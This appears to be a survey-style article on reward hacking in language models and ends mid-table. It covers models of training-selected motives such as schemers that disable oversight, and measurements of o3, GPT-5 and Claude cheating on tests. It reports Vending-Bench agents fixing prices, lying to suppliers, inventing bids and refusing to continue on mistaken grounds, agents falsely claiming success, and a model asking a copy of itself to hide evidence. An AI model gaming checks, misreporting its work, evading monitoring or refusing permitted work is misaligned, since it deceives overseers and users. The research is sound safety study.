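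The model assumes that an agent that reasons about reward gains nothing from getting better at a task directly, which is unlikely to be true, and it sorts every episode into one of two types. One commenter also pointed out that arithmetic carries over between tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Training on varied tasks favours whatever is useful in all of them, and that could include careful, honest debugging. The result is therefore a hypothesis about one way broader training could produce broader cheating, and it needs experiments on language models.

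### Motives that earn the same reward

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, moved from asking which behaviour training selects to asking which motives it selects, and proposed the behavioural selection model. They use "cognitive patterns" to mean anything inside a network that influences its choice of actions, such as a habit or a desire. A pattern gains influence when the actions it causes lead training to strengthen it. To predict which patterns will drive a released system, they propose drawing a causal graph of what those actions lead to and looking for patterns that cause their own selection.

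For a coding agent in training, the main path through the graph might be:

edits the test → test passes → episode earns high reward → training strengthens the pattern → pattern influences the released agent → agent has chances to gain lasting power

An AI system can aim for outcomes at any point along this path. A kludge is a patchwork of narrow motivations for early outcomes, such as getting tests to pass or pleasing the user, that together score well. A fitness-seeker aims for reward, or for whatever else causes its behaviour to be selected. A schemer aims for something beyond the selection process, such as long-term power, and wants to be selected only because that helps it reach this goal.

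Mallen's *Fitness-Seekers* (Redwood Research, 2026) divides fitness-seekers further. A reward-seeker wants a high reward in the current episode. An influence-seeker wants to be the pattern that shapes the released system's behaviour, and would give up reward to achieve that. If training rewards editing the test more than anything else, all of these types will edit it.

| Motive | Why it edits the test in training | What it may do after release |
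|---|---|---|
| Kludge | Passing tests is one of its aims | Repeats familiar tricks, even when nobody is grading |
| Reward-seeker | The edit raises its reward | Looks for new ways to score well, and may take over the scoring itself |
| Influence-seeker | A low score could lead training to weaken it | Hides anything that would make developers replace it |
| Schemer | It must survive training to pursue its long-term goal | Disables oversight once it expects to succeed |

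A perfect training score therefore doesn't show whether a system is a single-minded optimiser. A kludge can earn the maximum reward on familiar tasks yet have no plan for an unfamiliar one. Mallen considers kludges less dangerous because their tricks depend on circumstances like those in training. A schemer with the same score would look for the best way to advance its goal in any situation.

If the motives earn equal reward, something else must determine which one training produces. Mallen thinks fitness-seekers and schemers both benefit from being simple, because one goal covers every situation. But a schemer also has to reason that performing well serves its long-term goal, and check whether it is time to stop. Training never uses that check, so it may disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker.

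Carlsmith also thinks that this extra reasoning counts against schemers. But he notes that a huge range of long-term goals would motivate scheming, while only a few goals would make a system perform well for other reasons. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed system that is somewhat more capable than humans, understands its situation, and has been through standard training on varied, long tasks. This figure is a personal judgement, not a calculation.

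The starting mixture of motives may matter more than either argument. Geodesic shows that when two patterns earn the same reward, exact gradient ascent favours whichever starts out more common. Suppose an agent initially fails in 90% of episodes, succeeds out of a wish to help in 6%, and succeeds out of a wish to score well in 4%. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Under the update from Mei and colleagues, the wish to help lies behind about 92% of successes by the time the agent succeeds in 99% of episodes. If the two starting shares were swapped, the wish to score well would lie behind about 92% of successes, and the agent's record in training would look exactly the same.

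This suggests that developers could try to arrange the mixture before reinforcement learning begins. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes giving a model a mild wish to score well by whatever criteria the user describes. Redwood hopes that any cheating in training will strengthen this wish rather than a worse motivation. After release, the developers would tell the model that it will get full marks whatever it does, so it would have no reason to cheat.

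The idea was untested when Redwood published it, and Redwood lists several ways it could fail. A model that cheats by reflex would keep cheating, because it isn't acting on a wish that could be satisfied. The wish to score well might crowd out better motives. A model guaranteed full marks might also stop trying hard, which would protect against relentlessness, but people would not get the work they wanted from it.

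### Telling the motives apart

One way to distinguish these motives is what Mallen calls an honest test. Developers put a system in an isolated environment, truthfully tell it that it controls its own training process there, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A pure reward-seeker should do so even if it knows that the developers will retrain it afterward, because it cares only about the current episode. An influence-seeker or a schemer should decline so that it isn't caught. The test works only if the system believes the developers, who often deceive models during training and evaluation.

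Developers who catch a reward-seeker will probably train against the behavior that gave it away, which can also make matters worse. The result may be a better system, but it may also be one that no longer trusts honest tests, or an influence-seeker that would have passed them anyway. In the last two cases, harder training selects for motives that are more difficult to detect. Mallen expects competition to push companies into this training, since the alternatives are releasing a system that visibly misbehaves or falling behind.

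Even a single-minded fitness-seeker may have narrow ambitions. A reward-seeker whose episode ends within an hour gains nothing from a plan that takes a year, however relentless it is during that hour. But if it regards its entire deployment as one episode, seizing control of the scoring could become worthwhile. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes fitness-seekers as safer than classic schemers in many ways but still a serious concern.

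Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made the most important criticism of the behavioural selection model, which is that it leaves out what a system concludes when it thinks about its own motives. Mallen agreed in 2026 that this was a major omission and said that reflection might be the main cause of AI motivations. For example, a system that seeks reward but also cares slightly about the long term might, on reflection, stop seeking reward and keep its long-term interest, because wanting reward now gives it no reason to make sure it still wants reward later.

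Mallen also wished he had said more about culture. Evolution selected human drives such as curiosity and the desire for status, but people learn much of what they want from each other. AI systems that share memories or talk among themselves could change in a similar way after release. Mallen thought this would matter more once systems were more stable, since current ones tend to become unreliable over very long stretches of work. These concessions limit the model to predicting which motives training produces, not whether they last.

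His clarification also stressed that people often observe cheating without asking what motivates it. Researchers disagree about what motivates it in current models. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a 2026 forum essay, distinguishes reflexes that reward has instilled from the flexible pursuit of reward, and classes many everyday faults as reflexes. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus will readily agree that a user dislikes exaggerated claims of success, but keep making them. A system trying to please the user, or even to fool a careless judge, ought to change its approach.

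A critic replied that models do adapt to what they believe a grader wants, and cited experiments designed to measure this. The essayist accepted that finding but said it did not explain the faults he saw in ordinary use. Both could be right, because a model may pursue reward flexibly when it recognises a test and act out of habit elsewhere. Mallen thought in 2026 that current misbehaviour was still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembled fitness-seeking.

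### The proposal to train less hard

In August 2026, soon after news that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers, a LessWrong post called *We need to RL less* blamed too much reinforcement learning (RL). It argued that developers press models so hard to complete tasks that the models have no slack left to act on their better inclinations. It proposed that developers give up the last few per cent of performance and stop training at the edge of competence.

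A task is at the edge of a model's competence if the model will probably fail it on a single attempt but pass at least once in 64. The post suggested using tasks that the model passes about once in four attempts. It also raised the possibility of keeping a company's largest model lightly trained for conversation and research advice, and training smaller models heavily as programming specialists.

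The argument draws on *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, who calls its ideas speculative. 1a3orn cites Anthropic research that found that something resembling desperation becomes active inside a model as it keeps failing at a seemingly impossible task, and that this state makes cheating more likely. If models spend most of their training on tasks they usually fail, they may be in this state even in episodes where they eventually succeed. Reward would then strengthen the state along with the solution.

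1a3orn supports this with an experiment in which researchers allowed a model to write special cases for incorrect tests, then discarded every solution that did so. They trained a model on the remaining, honest solutions without telling it that special cases were acceptable, and it still cheated far more often than before. So some tendency to cheat can pass through training data that contains no successful cheats, perhaps in the reasoning that precedes the answers. However, the experiment did not vary the difficulty of the tasks, which is what the proposal would change.

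The other evidence in the post is even weaker. It includes the break-ins and a report that GPT-5.6 looked up the word "they" in five dictionaries while searching for papers on graph theory. These are signs of odd or harmful persistence, but they don't show that the amount of training caused it. Newer models have had more reinforcement learning than older ones, but they are also more capable and have more opportunities to do damage.

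1a3orn puts more of the blame on what the training tasks reward. Many tasks have no simulated user, so the model is never rewarded for reporting that it is stuck. Others reward giving up only when the problem appears early, such as a missing file. A model could reasonably learn from these tasks that it should never give up after hours of work. Training less on them would weaken that lesson, but adding long tasks where the model should stop and report the problem would correct it.

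In the two-action model, easier tasks would also do little by themselves to keep cheating from becoming common. Suppose a cheat always passes and the agent initially uses it in 1 in 10,000 attempts. If honest work passes once in 64 attempts, cheating earns about 0.98 more reward on average and takes about 5,100 steps to become common. If honest work passes once in four, cheating still earns 0.75 more and takes about 6,700 steps. The advantage becomes small only when honest work almost always succeeds. A grader that catches the cheat removes the advantage at any level of difficulty. This calculation holds honest skill fixed, but real agents would improve faster on easier tasks, so it probably understates the benefit of making tasks easier.

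It is also unclear whether training has pushed models as far as it can. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that training on long chains of reasoning, around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, yielded less than one bit of information per 10,000 tokens, because a pass or fail grade gives very little information about how a network should change. But making a one-in-a-million behavior certain takes only about 20 bits in principle, so even slow learning can select for cheating.

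Carlsmith's question from 2023 applies here too. The post assumes that most models basically want to be good before heavy training forces them to cheat, in which case stopping earlier preserves something valuable. But pretraining and the first stages of tuning may have left a mixture of motives, which stopping earlier would also preserve.

Readers' most forceful objection was that capability would be lost. One had asked Anthropic's model Fable how a mechanic in a video game worked, a question that nobody on the internet seemed to have answered. Fable found the game itself, worked around a download limit, read through 84 megabytes of decompiled source code and reported exactly how the mechanic worked. The reader wished the post's author good luck persuading people to give that up. This is the same persistence that the post criticizes, but in this case the user was delighted with it.

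The post's author answered that a model that cheats less might be useful enough to make up for the loss, but did not know whether this was true. Easier tasks can give more information per attempt. A task that a model passes a quarter of the time gives up to 0.81 bits, while one it passes once in 64 attempts gives at most 0.12. But what the model learns from the easier task is closer to what it can already do.

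Another commenter illustrated the trade-off with invented numbers. Suppose an easier task teaches a tenth as much as a hard one but does only a hundredth of the harm to the model's motives. A developer could then train on ten times as many easy tasks and get the same capability with a tenth of the harm. If each easy task did a tenth of the harm instead, the developer would pay ten times as much for a model that was just as capable and just as inclined to cheat. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth.

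## Cheating and giving up after reinforcement learning on hard tasks, 2025 to 2026

Whether developers should train agents less hard depends partly on how agents behave after current training. Since 2025, evaluators have measured how often agents cheat on difficult tasks, and have also recorded agents stopping too soon, losing track of the task, or falsely claiming success.

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which works out to at least 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run. METR's best guess is that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because agents can read the whole scoring function there, but those tasks may also be harder.

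METR found the cheats by inspecting suspiciously high scores and by having another model read transcripts. When METR compared the two methods on an older model, each missed cheats that the other caught, so the true rates may be much higher.

### Ignoring a rule or misreading a task

An agent that breaks a rule may have disregarded it, forgotten it or misunderstood the task, and METR tried to determine which. In one run, o3 planned to fetch the answer that the scoring program had already computed instead of working it out itself. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks it consistently answered "yes", which suggests it had misunderstood the task.

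METR also added instructions to one of the tasks and recorded how often o3's first response contained a plan to cheat. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces the results:

| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

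METR ran each version only 20 times, so a gap of ten percentage points is two runs and could easily be luck. Still, a model that hadn't realised cheating was unwelcome should have stopped when told, and o3 mostly carried on. It may have treated the tasks as a kind of game, as METR acknowledges. The people METR hired to do its tasks earned more for better scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. (A few found simpler ways, such as starting the clock late.)

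Other cases were harder to classify. One task allowed only a small set of operations, and models often used forbidden ones. METR left that task out of its count because it couldn't tell whether the models were breaking the rule to score better or had forgotten it. On another task, o3 searched for answers that it wrongly assumed were stored nearby, and METR counted this as cheating.

Instructions reduced cheating much more in one part of ImpossibleBench, where Zhong and colleagues tried several wordings on short programming puzzles with contradictory tests. In the loosest wording, they told models to follow the specification and pass all the tests without changing them. In the strictest, they told models to stop if a test was wrong, explain the fault, and not shape their code around it. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with the loosest wording to 1% with the strictest, and o3's fell from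 over 85% to 33%.

Under the loosest wording, the request is impossible to fulfill, since no program can meet the specification and honestly pass every test. A model that fits its code to the tests has followed one half of a contradictory request, so a high cheating rate under this wording is weak evidence of defiance. The strict wording prohibits this, so o3's remaining 33% cheating rate is better evidence of a model ignoring a prohibition.

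On large software projects, strict wording made less difference. GPT-5 cheated on 66% of the tasks under a looser wording and 54% under the strict one, while Claude Opus 4.1 went from 55% to 50%. Some of the cases counted as cheating may have been honest mistakes. In one task, the specification required new setting names to replace outdated ones, but the altered test passed only if the outdated name took priority. Opus 4.1 gave the outdated name priority and called this backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

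Low cheating rates can also mislead. ImpossibleBench counts a cheat only if the program then passes, so a weak model that tries to cheat and always fails gets the same cheating rate as one that never tries. Removing the opportunity also lowers the rate without changing how inclined a model is to cheat. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating almost disappeared, but the models also did worse on ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and blocked test edits, Opus 4.1's main way of cheating, but did not block the other methods.

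### Stronger models, harder tasks and more training

Rogero reports mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, found that they generally do, except among OpenAI's GPT models. Zhong and colleagues found the same, except that newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. On a third benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models cheated less. Differences in how companies train their models seem a likelier explanation for these mixed results than capability.

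Other studies in Rogero's survey address the effect of training more directly. In a joint study, OpenAI and Apollo Research taught o3 what users wanted and what the grading algorithm rewarded, then put the two in conflict. The model strongly favoured what the grader rewarded, increasingly so as training went on. This fits Carlsmith's expectation that training with little slack favours systems that aim at reward. In Kunvar Thaman's separate benchmark, reinforcement learning was also associated with more cheating. That association can't show how much of the cheating came from the amount of training and how much from scoring procedures that rewarded it.

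Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more often on the impossible version of a task when the original task was easier, the opposite of what they had expected. They suggest that a model may need to understand a complicated program before it can cheat on it. Repeated failure did seem to increase cheating, since the average rate rose from 33% to 38% when models could submit several times with feedback. Thaman, however, found that some models that behave well on standard tasks start cheating on harder variants. Giving models easier tasks might therefore not reduce cheating, at least when the scoring still rewards it.

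METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of a task set called MirrorCode, according to Rogero. It used elaborate methods to get at the grading material. Anthropic documented that the same model tried to recover the answer key in 18 runs of a web-browsing test and succeeded in two. The difference between these results is a reason not to treat any one percentage as a fixed property of a model.

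What counts as cheating also matters. Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at real programming problems, and the auditor judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Retrieving solutions invalidates a test of unaided problem-solving, but a working programmer who found a published fix would normally use it, so the finding is weak evidence that the model would break a restriction its user had set.

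### When cheating hides what a model can do

METR's main measure of ability is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard agent set-up. Sol had, for example, used its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored such runs:

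| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

A made-up example shows how the estimates can differ so much. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks that would each take a person a week. It solves 6 honestly, fails 4 and cheats on 10. Counting the cheats as failures gives a success rate of 30%, discarding them gives 60%, and counting them as successes gives 80%. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate drops to 50%, so it is under a week by the first method and over a week by the other two.

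Counting a cheat as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task without cheating. Its real success rate would be 80% if it could have solved all ten of the tasks it cheated on, and 30% if it could have solved none of them. METR did not consider any of its three estimates robust. Based on other test scores and the general trend, METR thought Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

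METR also saw Sol reason about the evaluation it was in, and OpenAI told METR of incidents inside the company, including some in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that all this was so visible, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post, and said that this did not change its conclusions. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, notes that OpenAI's own documentation for GPT-5.6 acknowledged instances of cheating.

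### What else changes when a model learns to cheat

An Anthropic study from November 2025 suggests that learning to game tests can lead a coding agent to misbehave in other ways. Anthropic examined a model that had learned to cheat in the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses to train its products. According to Rogero's summary, learning to cheat drastically increased other bad behaviour, including deceiving people, disrupting monitoring and sabotaging safety research.

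Sabotaging safety research does not help a program pass its tests, so a system that cared only about test scores would have little reason to do it unless the research threatened its future scores. The study therefore does not show that training produced a single-minded optimiser. The model seems instead to have picked up a general readiness to break rules, including by cheating on tests. That could be harder to contain than the pursuit of a single goal, because nobody could use the goal to predict where the model would misbehave.

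Further training on human ratings removed the bad behaviour from casual conversation, but not from more complex tasks. This resembles the estimation error that Maier and colleagues describe. If the corrective examples are mostly conversations, a model that behaves well only in conversation gets nearly the same ratings as one that behaves well in every task.

A different remedy, called inoculation prompting, worked better. Anthropic told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. A model that takes a shortcut after being told it may is following instructions, so the reward does not strengthen a habit of defying them. The shortcut and the reward can be the same with or without this permission, but training reinforces a different motive, and motives are what the behavioural selection model is meant to predict.

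In the experiment that 1a3orn cited, researchers did the reverse. Before training, they withdrew the model's permission to write special cases, and it cheated more afterwards. Together, the two results suggest that what a model has been told about its task matters, as well as how hard training pushes it to score. But nobody understands well why inoculation works, and Rogero notes that later research found gaps in it. Anthropic recommended using it alongside other protections.

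### Agents that give up

When Zhong and colleagues allowed it, GPT-5 usually handed impossible tasks to a person, which is good judgement. But agents also sometimes stop when the job could still be done. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) recorded many such cases by putting language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day to operate. It had to find suppliers, order goods by email, keep the machine stocked and set prices. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, or ended early if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. Each model had five runs, and one person did the same job for five hours.

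| Agent | Average final worth | Worst run | Average share of run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

Four of the nine models finished with less on average than the $500 they started with. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which beat the human on average, had a run in which it sold nothing.

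Most failures began when an agent tried to restock the machine on the morning of the delivery date given in a supplier's email, before the goods had arrived. Trying again later that day would have solved the problem, but the agents often turned to something irrelevant instead. In its shortest run, Sonnet also misread the rules and concluded that ten days without sales meant failure. It announced that it was closing the business, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime. When the simulation prompted it to continue, it refused on the grounds that the business no longer existed, although it still had most of its money.

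The agent's apparent unwillingness to continue came from a factual error. It could have kept going but refused because it had wrongly concluded that the business had closed. Stopping would have been reasonable if that were true. Gemini 1.5 Pro similarly produced despairing text about its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting balance. Better information might have kept either agent going.

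Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar mistake but did not give up. It checked its stock once, before a delivery arrived, and decided that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It then wrote to the supplier every day, shortening its deadline for legal action from 30 days to one second. A single-minded optimiser would have checked the stock again. The daily messages did not help the agent's profits, although an observer could easily describe them as relentless.

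Other agents stopped acting. In its worst run, o3-mini wrote about 1,300 messages saying it was moving on to the next day without issuing the command to do so. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini, it did not sell more and tended to wait for the next day instead of looking for sales. GPT-4o mini's behavior is closer to a real lack of willingness, because the model had ordered and sold goods in other runs.

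Running out of memory does not explain the pattern. The agents had access to only the most recent 30,000 tokens of their history and any notes they had saved, but Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after that memory filled up. Across the models, Backlund and Petersson found almost no correlation between when the memory filled up and when sales stopped. GPT-4o mini did worse with a longer memory.

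An agent can also stop early and say it has finished. In a 2026 study of transcripts from real programming sessions, described by Rogero, the research group Transluce found high rates of agents misreporting success or weakening the checks on their work, and judged nearly 2% of the transcripts to be severe cases. A false report is a lie only if the agent knew the work was unfinished, and an agent that has lost track of a long job can make the same report sincerely. Either way, stopping early is poor evidence of devotion to the user's task, because a system determined to get the program working would keep going. A system that wanted approval might well stop once it had a convincing report.

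### The same business in 2026

Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, later released a harder version, Vending-Bench 2. As Epoch AI describes it, agents run the business for a simulated year and deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers demanding refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. It is not comparable with scores from the original, which limited messages and counted unsold stock. *AutoVend* (2026) describes the competitive version of Vending-Bench 2, the Arena, in which several agents run one machine each.

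The later models made much more money. BusinessDay reports $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6, $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached an average of $11,182 when running alone, according to TechFeed. Agents that often shut down within weeks, as the early ones did, would struggle to reach that average. An occasional collapse is still possible, since four runs at $14,000 and one that ended with nothing would average about the same.

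They also did things that would get a human manager into trouble. In the Arena, Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Futurism reports that it also deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied doing so months later.

The instructions partly explain Opus 4.6's behaviour in Vending-Bench. According to BusinessDay, the model was told to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance after a year, so fixing prices was arguably following instructions, whereas models in the impossible coding tasks broke an explicit rule. Vending-Bench is therefore better suited to measuring how much restraint a model shows without being asked. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a real shop in the company's office under a plainer instruction to generate profits by stocking popular products. The shop came close to succeeding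 and failed in some curious ways. Comparing it with Vending-Bench cannot isolate the effect of the wording, since the model and the setting also differed.

Some models held back. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to collude and wrote that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, which Andon Labs published in May 2026, reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its immediate predecessors and earned less. Its reasons were less encouraging than Sonnet's. It skipped one price-fixing scheme because it was "risky and probably against the rules", and because it knew it was in a simulation, it sometimes considered what punishments the designers might have built in. Such restraint could disappear when a model expects no punishment, which is the weakness in titotal's argument about systems that survive deletion.

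The improvement did not last long. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 had planned to turn a competitor into a dependent customer whose prices it could dictate, and had lied to a supplier about a cheaper offer. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. If the difference is real, it suggests that models do not become steadily more or less ruthless with each release.

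In July, GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, competed in the Arena. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of how Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 and then cut its own price to $2.14. The cut reduced Sol's profit on each bottle from 65 cents to 64 and made its machine the cheapest on the street.

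TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids. That article and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) link Opus 5's $11,182 to the simulated vending competition, but TechFeed lists that figure as the model's average when it ran alone. In the competition, TechFeed puts Sol first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Because this was a single round, it can't show whether breaking agreements made a model more money.

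## Whether capable models fail through wrong aims or inconsistency, 2023 to 2026

Some agents on Vending-Bench lied and fixed prices to raise their balance, while others shut down a business that still had money. The risk from systems that pursue success at all costs depends partly on which kind of failure becomes more common as models improve. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* that greater intelligence would make AI systems more confused rather than more single-minded.

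Sohl-Dickstein, then a machine-learning researcher at Google, thought the usual story of AI catastrophe depended on an untested assumption that a very intelligent system will also be very coherent. By this he meant that it will pursue one well-defined goal far more consistently than any person or institution does. (Coherence arguments use the word differently, to describe preferences that do not expose a system to needless losses.) But people, the most intelligent creatures we know of, undermine their own plans and keep changing what they want. He proposed that greater intelligence makes an entity less coherent, or more of a "hot mess".

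### Ranking sixty entities

To test this, Sohl-Dickstein surveyed acquaintances. Four of them listed a total of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then ranked these by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The question about coherence had three parts: how well a single fixed utility function explained the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. He did not reveal his hypothesis, and he shuffled the list for each person.

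Entities that one group judged more intelligent tended to be ones the other group judged less coherent. This held among living creatures, organisations and AI models. The second group also judged AI models to be much less coherent than living creatures of the same judged intelligence.

Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study, and it provides only weak evidence. The eleven raters all knew him and had similar scientific training. They mostly agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, which suggests they understood the three-part question in different ways.

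One reader of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* thought the raters had ranked things by how simple they are to describe. An oak tree is simpler to describe than a rat, but a thirsty tree in a box won't pull a lever that dispenses water. If so, the survey found only that more intelligent things are more complicated to describe.

The same reader suspected that the way organisations were chosen for the list had created the pattern, because people think of notable organisations, and either intelligence or coherence can make an organisation notable. Suppose the two qualities are unrelated and each is found in half of all organisations. If nobody lists the organisations with neither, every unintelligent organisation on the list is coherent, but only half of the intelligent ones are. Intelligence then appears to reduce coherence even though it has no effect.

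The writer gwern argued that the ranking would not be reassuring even if it were accurate. A person may be far less coherent than an amoeba but can still kill huge numbers of them by pouring bleach down a drain. The US Congress ranked near the bottom for coherence, yet its laws still bind people. Lower coherence protects the weaker party only if it reduces a system's power faster than greater intelligence increases it, which the survey did not measure.

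Sohl-Dickstein had allowed for this possibility. He suggested that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. If total capability rises from 10 to 100 while the coherent share falls from 80% to 30%, effective capability still rises from 8 to 30. Another reader argued that developers select for effective capability, because a system too incoherent to finish its work will do badly in training and the market. That is a good reason to expect systems to be at least coherent enough for commercial work, but it does not imply that all of a system's work serves one goal.

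### Splitting error into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein later moved to Anthropic, where he and four colleagues replaced the rankings with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave a model the same task many times and worked out how much of its error was consistent:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how widely individual answers scatter around that average. Statisticians usually estimate both by training a model several times, but Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and varied the random sampling that produced its answers. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt. They collected at least 30 answers per question.

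An incoherence of 0 means that the model makes the same error every time, and 1 means that all of its error comes from scatter. Both terms can be computed in several ways. The simplest is the Brier score, which treats an answer as a list with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and takes the squared distance from the correct list. Some invented behaviours on a question with four options show how it works:

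| Behaviour over many runs | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same wrong answer | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 50% |
| Right half the time, otherwise the same wrong answer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Right 90% of the time, otherwise the same wrong answer | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 90% |

The best model in the table is also the most incoherent. For coding tasks, Hägele and colleagues scored each software test as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If a model passes a test with probability *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)², the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), and the total error is 1 − *p*. Incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, so on a single test it equals *p*, the pass rate. Over many tests, it averages the pass rates, giving more weight to the tests the model fails most often.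 A high figure therefore means that most of the model's failures are on tests it can sometimes pass.

A low incoherence score can come from a lack of skill as well as from a wrong aim. An agent that fails every time because it lacks the skill for a task has an incoherence of 0, and so does an agent that plays CoinRun competently but always runs past the coin. Squared bias therefore combines gaps in ability with competent pursuit of the wrong goal, the two things it is most important to separate when forecasting relentlessness. Consistent cheating may not show up at all, because a model that always passed the tests by a trick would have no error to split into bias and variance.

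### Longer reasoning, more scattered errors

The experiments, run in the summer of 2025, covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science questions from the benchmark GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and 500 real software problems from SWE-bench. Hägele and colleagues also used a safety questionnaire with questions such as whether the model would accept being switched off or having its training goals changed.

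The researchers sorted questions by the average length of a model's reasoning, and software problems by the number of actions it took. Incoherence rose with both measures across the models and benchmarks they tested. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers in almost every sample. A model with a stable goal of staying on should answer more consistently, though questionnaire answers are only weak evidence of how a model would act.

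Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The longer half was much more incoherent, although about as accurate. They found the same thing when they split the attempts at each software problem by the number of actions.

This comparison rules out the simplest explanation, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes scatter. A long chain of reasoning may justify more of the possible answers than a short one, which would be a property of the question. Or a model may make an unusual mistake early in a run and need more steps because of it, so that the mistake causes both the length and the unusual result.

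Giving models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect that this gives a model more chances to notice and correct mistakes, but the companies do not publish how their budgets work.

Averaging several answers had a stronger effect. The researchers collected 320 answers per GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while the bias stayed the same. If a model has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.02, averaging four answers cuts the variance to 0.005 and the incoherence from 67% to 33%. Averaging can't undo an action such as deleting a customer's files, even if the agent leaves the files alone in three other runs.

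### Larger models

Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on MMLU, grouping the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group, and on the easy questions their errors were also less incoherent. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance as size increased, so incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy.

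A rise of this kind can accompany an improvement in every respect that a user would notice:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
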